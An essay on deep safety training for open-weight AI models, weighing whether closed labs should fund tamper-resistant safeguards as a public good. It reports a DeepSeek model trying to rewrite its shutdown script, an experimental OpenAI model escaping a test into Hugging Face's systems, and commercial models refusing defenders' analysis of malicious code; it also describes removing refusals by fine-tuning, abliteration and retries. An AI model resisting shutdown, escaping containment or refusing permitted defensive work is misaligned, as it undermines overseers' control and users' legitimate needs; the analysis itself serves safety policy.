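# Deep safety training research as a public good for open-weight developers

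## Open-weight models, removable safeguards and the question of who pays

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Closed labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and let people use the models but not download the weights.

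Most safeguards on current models work only while the developer holds the weights. Once someone else has a copy, some of those safeguards are absent and the rest can be removed with modest effort. Researchers have therefore looked for deep safety training, which changes a model's knowledge or dispositions so thoroughly that later modification does not easily undo it. It is most useful to developers who publish their weights, such as the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. Closed labs have much less use for it in their own products, but some people argue that they should pay for the research anyway.

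### What a download contains

ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' servers. People, and programs that connect through an interface called an API, send requests and receive only the answers. The company can therefore see every request, block dangerous requests and answers with a classifier (a smaller model that screens them), ban a customer, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such measures require control over access to the model, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights.

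A developer can publish its filter next to the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this can be very valuable, but add that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable the filter. It is a separate program, and leaving it out takes less work than installing it. In a test that the safety organisation Concordia AI ran in late November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 12% with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who runs such a model from downloaded weights without adding a filter faces the higher rate.

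Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have released a better version but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

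"Open source" is a loose name for these models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Outsiders can edit the finished weights, but without the data and a very large computing budget, they cannot repeat the original training with some of the data left out, so only the original developer can add a safeguard that has to be there from the start.

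None of this makes open release a mistake. AISI lists among its benefits that users can host a model privately, adapt it, rely on it staying the same, and do kinds of safety research that need the weights. Defenders sometimes need a model that no outside party controls. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face first tried commercial American models for the investigation. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports that those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

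### Refusal training, and why researchers call it shallow

The download does include whatever training has put into the weights. In pretraining, a model picks up most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from a corpus of trillions of words and word fragments. Developers then train it on far less material to behave as an assistant. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they rated higher.

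Refusal training does not remove what a model learned in pretraining. A model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents still has whatever chemistry it learned. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, describes refusal training as a "thin behavioral layer" over knowledge that stays in the weights.

The standard way to remove a model's refusals is fine-tuning, which here means training the finished model further on a small set of examples of compliance. Another technique, "abliteration", edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing. Removal only has to be done once, and most people who want such a model can download a copy that someone else has already modified. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Sometimes an attacker does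 not need a modified model at all. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

Shallow safety training changes how a model answers but leaves the underlying capability in place, so brief fine-tuning undoes it. Methods meant to remove a capability from a finished model, known as "unlearning", can turn out to be shallow too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples brought the capability back.

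The term "shallow" dates to 2024, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained chat models with the untrained versions, word by word, on harmful requests. The models differed mostly in the first few words of the answer, where the trained model had learned to write something like "I cannot". After that they were much alike, so an attacker who could force the answer to start with a phrase of agreement often got the rest. "Shallow" originally described how far into an answer the training reached. It later also came to describe how easily the training can be removed, since fine-tuning that shifts those first few words is enough to reduce refusals.

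### Two things that deep training might protect

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone who holds the weights to remove a safeguard. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and the practical hope is to make doing so sufficiently onerous. The natural measure is the circumvention cost, the money and effort needed to restore a removed or blocked capability. This cost has a rough ceiling, because an attacker never needs to spend more than it would take to teach the capability to a comparable model that never had it.

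Researchers use "deep safety training" to describe work with two different aims, and arguments about funding go wrong when they confuse the two.

One aim is to block a dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, from people who will work to get it back. The best-known approach is pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on the dangerous subject before the model is first trained. If it works, an attacker who strips out the model's refusals is left with a model that knows little about the subject. But some dangerous knowledge is also useful. Casper and colleagues single out hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same skills and nobody yet knows how well filtering can separate the two.

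The other aim is to make a model's good dispositions, such as honesty or not resisting shutdown, survive later changes to the model. Here the threat is often ordinary fine-tuning rather than an attacker. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own documents wants it to stay as well behaved as before, but its behaviour may get worse. Casper and colleagues cite work in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after being fine-tuned to write insecure code. A method that survived ordinary customisation would help such a company a lot, even if a determined attacker could still defeat it quickly. One proposal is to add documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data.

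Achieving one of the two aims does not ensure the other. A model with no knowledge of virology may still deceive its user, and a terrorist with a graphics card can retrain a model that has good character.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Three Chinese companies usually publish the weights of their main models. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it as the highest-scoring open-weight model overall on 3 December. Z.ai's latest GLM model, GLM-5.3, ranks first among open-weight models at hacking tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). DeepSeek, whose recent releases include V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash, mostly uses the permissive MIT licence. On 3 December it restated its commitment to open weights, but the same policy attaches conditions to future releases, according to *DeepSeek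 sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (TechNode, 2026).

Alibaba publishes the weights of some models and withholds others. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, its strongest model, without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, which is only partly right. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, only through its API. The first Max model with public weights was Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), and it remains the only one. Alibaba still plans to publish the weights of the smaller Qwen4 models.

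Meta has moved the other way. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights, then released a small open model in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026) and a large one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). The October release came with conditions, including a licence with "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The claim in that title held until 1 December, when Amazon (2026) released Ergo with open weights and reported that it solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding test, against 56.6% for Muse Spark Open and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

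OpenAI and Google keep their main models closed but also publish the weights of smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI lists gpt-oss-120b for OpenAI and, for Google, Gemma 4 31B, which was released in April 2026 under a restrictive licence. gpt-oss-120b came out within days of GPT-5 and scored about nine points lower on Epoch's index of general capability. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give as an example of models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The French company Mistral also publishes weights.

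People use these models heavily. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. The count covers only one marketplace and leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware. Price is surely part of the reason for the heavy use. One long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

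### How far behind they are

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured in time. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, so its lag at release was 64 days. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the open-weight frontier was then 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at release. Several flagship releases since 2024 have lagged by two to six months. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The six to twelve months that Casper and colleagues quote is an older estimate.

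A general index is only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities, and hacking is the only one with several direct measurements. AISI found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Barry estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI warns against extrapolating from its figure, because closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026 and it could not tell from its results how soon open models would repeat it.

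The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests. Amazon's figures fit this explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks that Amazon had kept private. Even on the private tasks, Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, a closed model from April. Amazon has its own model to sell, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

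In late 2026, open-weight models seem to trail publicly available closed models by roughly three to seven months, though private tests suggest a longer lag. Labs may also have stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka notes. If the lag holds, a capability that closed labs guard with filters and monitoring this winter will probably be available by next autumn in a model that anyone can edit.

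### Why a closed lab might rank this research low

Tamper resistance protects a model against outsiders who hold its weights, and a lab faces no such adversaries as long as its weights stay secure. Its adversaries are customers who try to persuade the model to do things it should refuse through the API, and the lab can use classifiers, logs and account closures against them. If someone finds a way round the refusals, the lab can retrain the model or add a filter within days. Outsiders can fine-tune its models only through a service that the lab runs and can monitor.

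Deep methods can also have drawbacks for such a lab. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, the most expensive step, and mistakes may not show until pretraining ends. Filtering may also remove abilities that sell, such as coding skill, which Bengio and colleagues cite as both valuable to legitimate customers and useful for attacks. A lab that controls access can keep a sensitive capability in the model and offer it only to vetted customers, whereas a model that never learned the subject can't help legitimate users such as vaccine researchers.

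There are exceptions to this low ranking. Tamper resistance would matter a great deal to a lab if thieves stole its weights, and OpenAI and Google need some protection for the open models they publish. Every lab would also like good dispositions to survive its own later training, so the low ranking applies mainly to keeping capabilities blocked against a determined attacker. But a lab that chooses safety projects for the benefit of its own products can reasonably put this one well down the list.

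The choice is complicated because the results would not stay in the lab. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider can't easily keep anyone from using. A published training method meets both conditions, since Moonshot's use of it leaves no less for DeepSeek, and neither company needs permission to read the paper. Public goods tend to be underfunded because everyone who would benefit can wait for somebody else to pay, which economists call free riding. A closed lab that funded deep safety training would be paying for protection that appears mostly in other companies' models, several of which compete with its own at a fraction of the price. Would other companies' use of the method give the lab a reason to pay for it?

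## The case that closed labs should pay

People who answer yes rely on claims that different authors have mostly made separately. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Harm from open-weight models falls on everyone, including people who never use them.
2. Once someone has published a safety method, other developers can reuse it at no further research cost.
3. Closed labs hold scarce inputs to the research: computing power for pretraining experiments, classifiers, and knowledge of how people try to misuse models.
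4. Open-weight developers invest too little in the research themselves.
5. Developers use the methods that others publish.
6. So closed labs should fund research on deep safety training and publish the results.

### Who bears the harm

Abusive imagery is the clearest present-day case. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found that offenders prefer to make it with open models because these run offline on their own devices, where nobody can moderate the output. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites that finding and describes sexual deepfakes as one of the first areas where AI is doing widespread and devastating harm. The victims did not choose the model and have no dealings with its developer.

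For text models, the concern is mostly about future harm. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) regard the risk as global because people can run an open model anywhere, including in countries with no advanced AI industry. They also wrote, in July 2025, that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse. Casper and colleagues leave open how much risk open-weight models add to the risk from closed ones. The harm would probably fall largely on strangers, but any estimate of its size would be much less certain.

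The part that would fall on a closed lab is harder still to estimate. Its staff and customers would suffer from a pandemic or a large cyberattack like anyone else, and voters might demand strict rules for the whole industry. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that one misuse could end openness, which would rid the closed labs of some of their cheapest competitors. A closed lab might conceivably come out ahead commercially.

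### Paying once for something everyone can use

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the knowledge that safety research produces, which developers can share, from the computing power, money and skilled people it requires. Those inputs are rival. For example, chips running one experiment can't run another at the same time.

Economists use the term "club good" for something that many people can share but that its owner can keep others from using, such as a subscription journal. A training method is a club good as long as the lab keeps it secret, and it becomes a public good when the lab publishes it. The argument is therefore that closed labs should both fund the research and publish it. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that secrecy would last, since AI safety researchers normally post their papers and code openly and restricted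 knowledge tends to spread eventually.

They also describe a "safety-capability paradox". Some safety work makes models more capable, so publishing it can help a rival company or country. Data filtering should have this problem less than most methods, because it is meant to limit what a model learns. Still, a lab that published a full account of its filtering would reveal something about how it prepares its training data, which companies seldom disclose even when they release a model's weights.

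A developer that reuses a published filter can skip nearly all the work of developing it, but still has to run it over its own training data. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering system that took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model afterwards, although it also threw out many harmless documents. The team that develops a filter has much more to do, because it has to try several filters, train a model on the output of each, and then attack every one of those models to see what survives.

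### What closed labs have that others lack

Experiments on pretraining data are slow, since a filter's mistakes may not show until training ends. Results from small models may also not carry over to larger ones. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models therefore need more thorough filtering. Finding out would require training models close to the size that companies release, and few organisations can afford to do that for an experiment.

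Closed labs have also built tools for their own services that could help. The examples from Anthropic in 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, include Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts, and Clio, a system for studying how people use a model without exposing individual users. A classifier for live requests would need adapting before it could sort trillions of words of training text. But the lab would already have done a good part of the work by deciding what counts as dangerous and collecting examples. It also sees what would-be attackers ask for. Moonshot can see this only on its own service, not when people run Kimi on their own machines.

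There is some evidence that closed labs' resources make a difference. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found that only one developer, OpenAI, had reported maliciously fine-tuning its own model (gpt-oss) before release to see how harmful the result would be. But in a talk, Casper credited a leading demonstration that filtering can remove biological knowledge to EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and Oxford, none of which is a closed lab. Closed labs' resources seem to matter more for showing that a method works at full scale than for inventing it.

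### Why open-weight developers invest too little

Casper and colleagues write that private developers' incentives to research robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models are "currently limited". They call the science of managing these models' risks a collective good that will take collective effort to build. They also say the work is unattractive to individual researchers, because enough tampering will defeat any safeguard, so a lot of effort can produce only a modest result.

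Open-weight developers have little commercial reason to do this research. A software company choosing between Kimi and DeepSeek compares them on coding skill and price. It won't pay more for a model that would be useless to a stranger who wanted to make a nerve agent. A developer that did the research would bear the whole cost, its competitors could copy the result, and most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers. Blomquist and colleagues describe the same pattern for AI safety in general.

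Developers' published documentation is consistent with this. None of the ten sets mentions training for tamper resistance, though Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may not document everything it does. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues expect such protections to remain underused unless developers get greater incentives, clearer norms or more support.

Open-weight developers do not pay for the research, but that doesn't prove they shouldn't. In their later article, Özcan and colleagues argue that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and OpenAI must be as committed to making their models safe as they are to releasing them. This resembles the principle that polluters should pay for cleanup. Someone who accepts that principle can still want a closed lab to pay for the research, just as a town may clean a river while it argues with the factory upstream. The risk is that open-weight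 developers would then have less reason to pay for it themselves.

### Whether developers would use the results

The claim that open-weight developers won't fund the research is in tension with the claim that they will use it. If Moonshot gains too little from a safeguard to pay for its invention, it may also gain too little to bother installing it. Both claims can be true only if the research is the expensive part, and what a developer gives up in money, time, capability or customers by using a method is small enough for it to accept for its own reasons.

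*Current work in AI alignment*, a talk by the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2020), discusses ways to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of insisting on AI systems that act in line with human values. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, attributes two approaches to Christiano. Companies and governments can become willing to pay the tax, or researchers can lower it until developers are willing to pay what remains. Christiano was speaking of AI in general rather than open weights, but research on deep safety training fits the second approach well, because a closed lab would spend a large sum once and every later developer would spend less.

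Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and then joined Anthropic, has made the most direct case that other companies would follow a leading company's example. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, one way a leading AI company can reduce risk is to "develop and export cheap safety measures". He thinks a company that chooses its measures well can get very large safety benefits with very little sacrifice.

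Karnofsky's evidence comes from farming. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and companies agreed quickly, especially once a few had gone first. Karnofsky told the interviewer, Wiblin, that perhaps half or more of the pledges had been kept. Karnofsky says the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the hens somewhat. Someone first had to work out what a cage-free standard should contain, and Karnofsky wants people to do the same for AI by finding measures that make a company's models much safer without making it fall behind its competitors.

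Karnofsky does not claim that AI will go the same way, and it might not. The egg pledges came after protesters turned up, so they are better evidence for publishing a standard and then pressing companies to adopt it than for publishing alone. In the same interview, Karnofsky said that many people in AI do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. A company run by such people would adopt a safeguard only if it cost almost nothing or brought some other advantage. Karnofsky is also not neutral, as he acknowledged to Wiblin, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president.

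So the claim that developers use published methods is the least well supported of the five. The value of the research also depends on this claim more than on the others, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Why a worthwhile project can go unfunded

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the standard theory of public goods in 1954. With an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer compares the price of one more loaf with what that loaf is worth to the buyer. With a public good, one more unit serves everybody at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and what it is worth to all of them together. The efficient amount is the amount at which the two are equal:

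MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁, the marginal benefit to the first party, is what one more unit of the good is worth to it. The sum runs over all n parties who benefit, and MC, the marginal cost, is the cost of producing that unit. Economists call this equation Samuelson's condition. A company that acts only for itself stops much earlier, when its own MB equals MC, because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. That ignored benefit grows as the benefit spreads more widely.

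Mancur Olson described an exception in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Sometimes one member of a group gains so much from a public good that it would pay the entire cost rather than go without. The others then get it for free. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states, and suggest that a great power might provide AI safety in its own interest and benefit the rest of the world as a side effect. For a closed lab, the same test is whether its own share of the gain exceeds the whole cost of the research.

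### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the research costs $50 million. Suppose also that the expected harm from open-weight models is $10 billion. Expected harm is the damage from each possible bad outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up, so a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be enough to produce that figure. The method removes 5% of the harm where developers adopt it, and the adoption rate is 30%. Society's gain is then:

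$10 billion × 5% × 30% = $150 million

The research would provide $150 million worth of protection for $50 million, so society as a whole should want it done. But a closed lab that bears 10% of the harm, which is probably an overestimate, would gain only $15 million. It would lose $35 million by funding the research alone, so it won't pay if it considers only its own interests. The open-weight developers don't pay either, so the research isn't done.

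At 30% adoption, an actor would have to bear at least a third of the harm to gain enough from paying for the research without other funders. Probably no company bears that much, but the government of a large country might.

Several labs could also split the cost. If four labs each bore 10% of the harm, each would gain $15 million and pay $12.5 million. If one pulled out, the other three would each owe $16.7 million, more than they would gain, and the deal would collapse, so each of the four has a good reason to stay in. With a fifth lab in the same position, that reason disappears, because any one lab could stay out and still benefit while the other four paid.

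The gains change in proportion to the adoption rate:

| Adoption rate | Gain to society | Gain to society minus research cost | Gain to a lab bearing 10% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$50 million | $0 |
| 10% | $50 million | $0 | $5 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $100 million | $15 million |
| 60% | $300 million | $250 million | $30 million |
| 100% | $500 million | $450 million | $50 million |

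Each extra percentage point of adoption is worth $5 million to society and $500,000 to the lab. With these numbers, the research is worth its cost to society only if adoption exceeds 10%. Even if every open-weight developer adopted the method, the lab would only break even, so it has no selfish reason to pay at any level of adoption.

Adoption deserves separate attention, even though the formula treats the size of the harm and the effectiveness of the method the same way. A higher estimate of the harm also raises the value of other projects aimed at the same danger, so it does little to favour this one. Researchers can measure effectiveness before they publish by attacking their own model. But adoption depends on what other companies decide after the money has been spent, and it could easily be close to zero.

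The 30% adoption figure has to mean that the adopting developers account for 30% of the expected harm. Adoption by Moonshot or DeepSeek alone might change the sum a lot, while adoption by twenty small companies whose models nobody would use for an attack could barely change it. Developers who would have used an equally good method anyway should not count.

The example also favors the research in other ways. It leaves out what adopters spend, which would reduce society's gain. It assumes that the project works. If there were only a one in three chance of finding a method that removed 5% of the harm, the expected gain at 30% adoption would fall to $50 million and society would only break even. The example also assumes that the benefit rises steadily with adoption, which would be wrong if attackers could switch to a model whose developer had not adopted the method.

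### Why one good result may be enough

Public goods differ in how people's contributions combine. Cuts to greenhouse gas emissions add up, so every country's cuts help. Research on a training method is closer to a best-shot good, whose level depends on the single most successful contributor. Suppose ten teams each publish a safeguard that an attacker can remove for $100. The best available safeguard then costs $100 to remove, not $1,000. If another team publishes one that costs $1 million to remove, every developer can use it, and the other ten hardly matter.

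Blomquist and colleagues give robustness techniques as an example of a best-shot good. For such goods, they advise concentrating resources on the key technical problems while making sure that the solution can spread around the world. This helps the case for closed labs, because if the best result is the one that counts, a serious attempt by one or two organisations with very large computers is better than thirty developers each spending a little on their own. It also does not matter much if most of the industry contributes nothing to the research, as long as somebody does it well.

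There is still reason to fund more than one project, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work, and trying several makes it more likely that at least one will. If five independent approaches each had a 20% chance of success, a funder that backed all five would have about a 67% chance of at least one success. Casper and colleagues also expect imperfect safeguards to do more in combination than alone, and to that extent the contributions do add up.

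This is true only of the research. Even a very good method doesn't protect a model if its developer doesn't use it, so protection across all open-weight models may behave more like a weakest-link good, whose level depends on the contributor who does least.

### From a public gain to a lab's obligation

If the five claims hold and the numbers are close to those in the example, somebody should pay for the research, but it takes a further argument to show that closed labs should. A lab that cared only about its own position would fund the research only if it gained another $35 million in private benefit, received an equivalent subsidy, or was legally required to.

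People often hold the leading developers responsible for AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues think this is reasonable, and worry that calling safety a global public good may dilute that responsibility by making it everyone's. Companies may also invest less if they expect to bear the costs and then have to share the results. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues describe the problem as too complex for any single organisation and want public and philanthropic funders to support the basic research.

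The better reason to look to closed labs is that some of them say they care about more than their own share of the benefit. Karnofsky told Wiblin that safety is what Anthropic ultimately cares about most. A company that puts safety first should count both the $15 million of benefit it would receive in the example and the $135 million that would go to other people. It would break even if it valued a dollar of harm avoided by others at about 26 cents of its own money, which does not seem much to ask of such a company. But it would also have to consider whether another project could prevent more than $150 million of harm for the same $50 million.

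## The case that the money is better spent elsewhere

The main critics were writing about open-weight models in general, and most did not ask who should pay for research on making them safer, but their arguments still bear on the funding question. The $50 million would be better spent elsewhere if no safeguard survived the release of the weights, if developers ignored a good one, or if it were easier to prevent the harm by withholding dangerous models or using measures outside the model.

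### Anyone with the weights can undo the safeguard

The bluntest statement comes from Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, a late July 2026 issue of his AI newsletter. One section is headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". (Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time.) He argues that people can easily strip all the restrictions and safety mechanisms from a model they have downloaded, so its safety depends on what it could do without them.

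Mowshowitz's main example is Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and opened to only a few partners. He thinks open models will probably have similar skills within a year, and he sees three possible responses: fix enough software flaws in time, do nothing and take the damage, or find a way to make open models safe despite the capability. He thinks the last is impossible and expects a mixture of the other two, followed by the same problem with the next jump in capability.

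Earlier in July, Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* had made the same argument about one release. Users reported that Moonshot's new model had no safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz thought it would be foolish to rely on such safeguards anyway, because Moonshot was about to publish the weights and the worst person in the world would then remove the safeguards. He put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%.

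The objection is hardest to answer for hacking. Mowshowitz considers hacking and general coding largely the same skill, and quotes a security researcher who says that Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to hack. On this account, the model could hack because it was good at code and mathematics. If so, removing documents about hacking from the training data might do little, and removing enough to make a difference might leave the model bad at programming.

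This objection rejects an assumption behind claim 2 of the argument for funding, that research can produce a method worth reusing. It doesn't dispute claims 1, 3 or 4. In the invented example, the method removed 5% of the harm wherever developers adopted it. If the true figure is zero, the $50 million is lost even if every developer adopts the method.

The usual reply is that Mowshowitz's reasoning fits shallow safety training much better than deep. If a model was trained on filtered data, an attacker has to put the missing knowledge back, which takes data, money and some skill. Casper says that curating the training data improves tamper resistance roughly tenfold. But a tenfold improvement can still leave resistance low, and in the same talk he says current techniques resist a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best, where a step is one small adjustment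 to the weights.

Supporters of the research can also argue that a safeguard need not stop everyone to be useful, since many people who would misuse a model could not retrain one. This argument is weakened by the fact that one capable person can retrain the model and post the result for everyone else, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. AI agents are also getting better at the engineering that retraining requires.

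Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares many of Mowshowitz's worries but is less certain. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, he wrote that there might be promising ways to make open models safer, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training a model in separable modules. He thinks tests should show whether such methods reduce the risk. That seems right, since "nothing can fix this" is a prediction about research that few people have yet tried at full scale.

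### One developer's refusal may be enough

Even if somebody found a method that held up, every important open-weight developer would have to use it for it to work, either by choice or because a government required it. No authority can require it worldwide. If five companies publish protected models and a sixth publishes an equally capable one without protection, an attacker can download the sixth.

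The record of open-weight developers partly supports this objection. According to *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, many open-model developers have included few significant guardrails. A company that skips even refusal training may be unlikely to adopt filtering, which is much harder to correct.

Critics could cite Kimi K3 as an example in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz reported that Moonshot's technical post discussed benchmarks at length but contained almost nothing about risks, and that the company did not submit the model to the White House for its 30-day review. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, commented: "I guess the program really is voluntary". Mowshowitz also presumed that Moonshot would not comply in practice with Californian or European rules on frontier AI, and that neither government would act on this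 for now.

The missing review is weaker evidence than Ball's joke suggests. An executive order of 2 June told American agencies to adopt a voluntary review framework by 1 August, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. At the end of July, the White House was still circulating a draft to American labs. Staying out of an unfinished American scheme does not show that a Chinese company would turn down a useful training method.

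The objection contradicts claim 5, that developers use the methods others publish. It also contradicts the worked example's assumption that the benefit rises in proportion to adoption, since 30% adoption might bring almost none of the benefit instead of 30% of it. If a safeguard takes years to spread, its benefit shrinks further, because the capability it protects against gets cheaper to build from scratch every year.

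Karnofsky's answer to the question of adoption was to make the measure cheap enough for companies to accept. Mowshowitz's own remarks suggest another answer. If open-weight developers skip refusal training partly because anyone can remove it, we can learn little from their current behaviour about how they would treat a method that worked.

Fairly few companies would have to agree, too. Thousands of people publish modified models, but only a handful of developers train the strong ones from scratch, and most of those developers are Chinese. One government could therefore, at least in principle, require a safeguard of nearly all of them. Mowshowitz, who says he has no inside information, believes that China's leadership means to benefit from open release for as long as it can but is prepared to "come down hard" when it has to. A government in that position might prefer a rule about training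 data to a ban on its most successful AI exports, though it might act only after something had gone badly wrong.

### Withholding the model, or preparing for it

Deep safety training assumes that a developer will publish the weights. Many people who work on AI policy think the decision to publish is the one to influence. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing can keep the weights private so outsiders can't tamper with them, and a harmless model doesn't need the safeguard.

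Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system that would let developers release a model as openly as they can show is safe. Evaluators would test each model against specific threats, and developers would have to supply what AISI calls a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model meets a defined standard. Amodei wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt the less capable models that startups and universities produce.

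Each developer currently decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, then published it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target. It loosens whenever a company releases a more dangerous model, because the next company can then compare its own model with that one. They also note that in mid-2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. General scores don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to test this.

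A developer can also release a model in stages. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* proposes borrowing "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and allows time to fix it before going public. Defenders would get to use a powerful model, perhaps through an API, before anyone could download it. The thread recommends making this compulsory only if open models seem to be catching up with closed ones. The thread's ideal was a lag of a year or two, then the status quo by its account. The lag is now months, so the condition is closer to being met. Mowshowitz relays a suggestion that researchers who need to see inside a model could get that access without a public release, but he warns that the weights could still leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did after the company gave download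 links to approved users.

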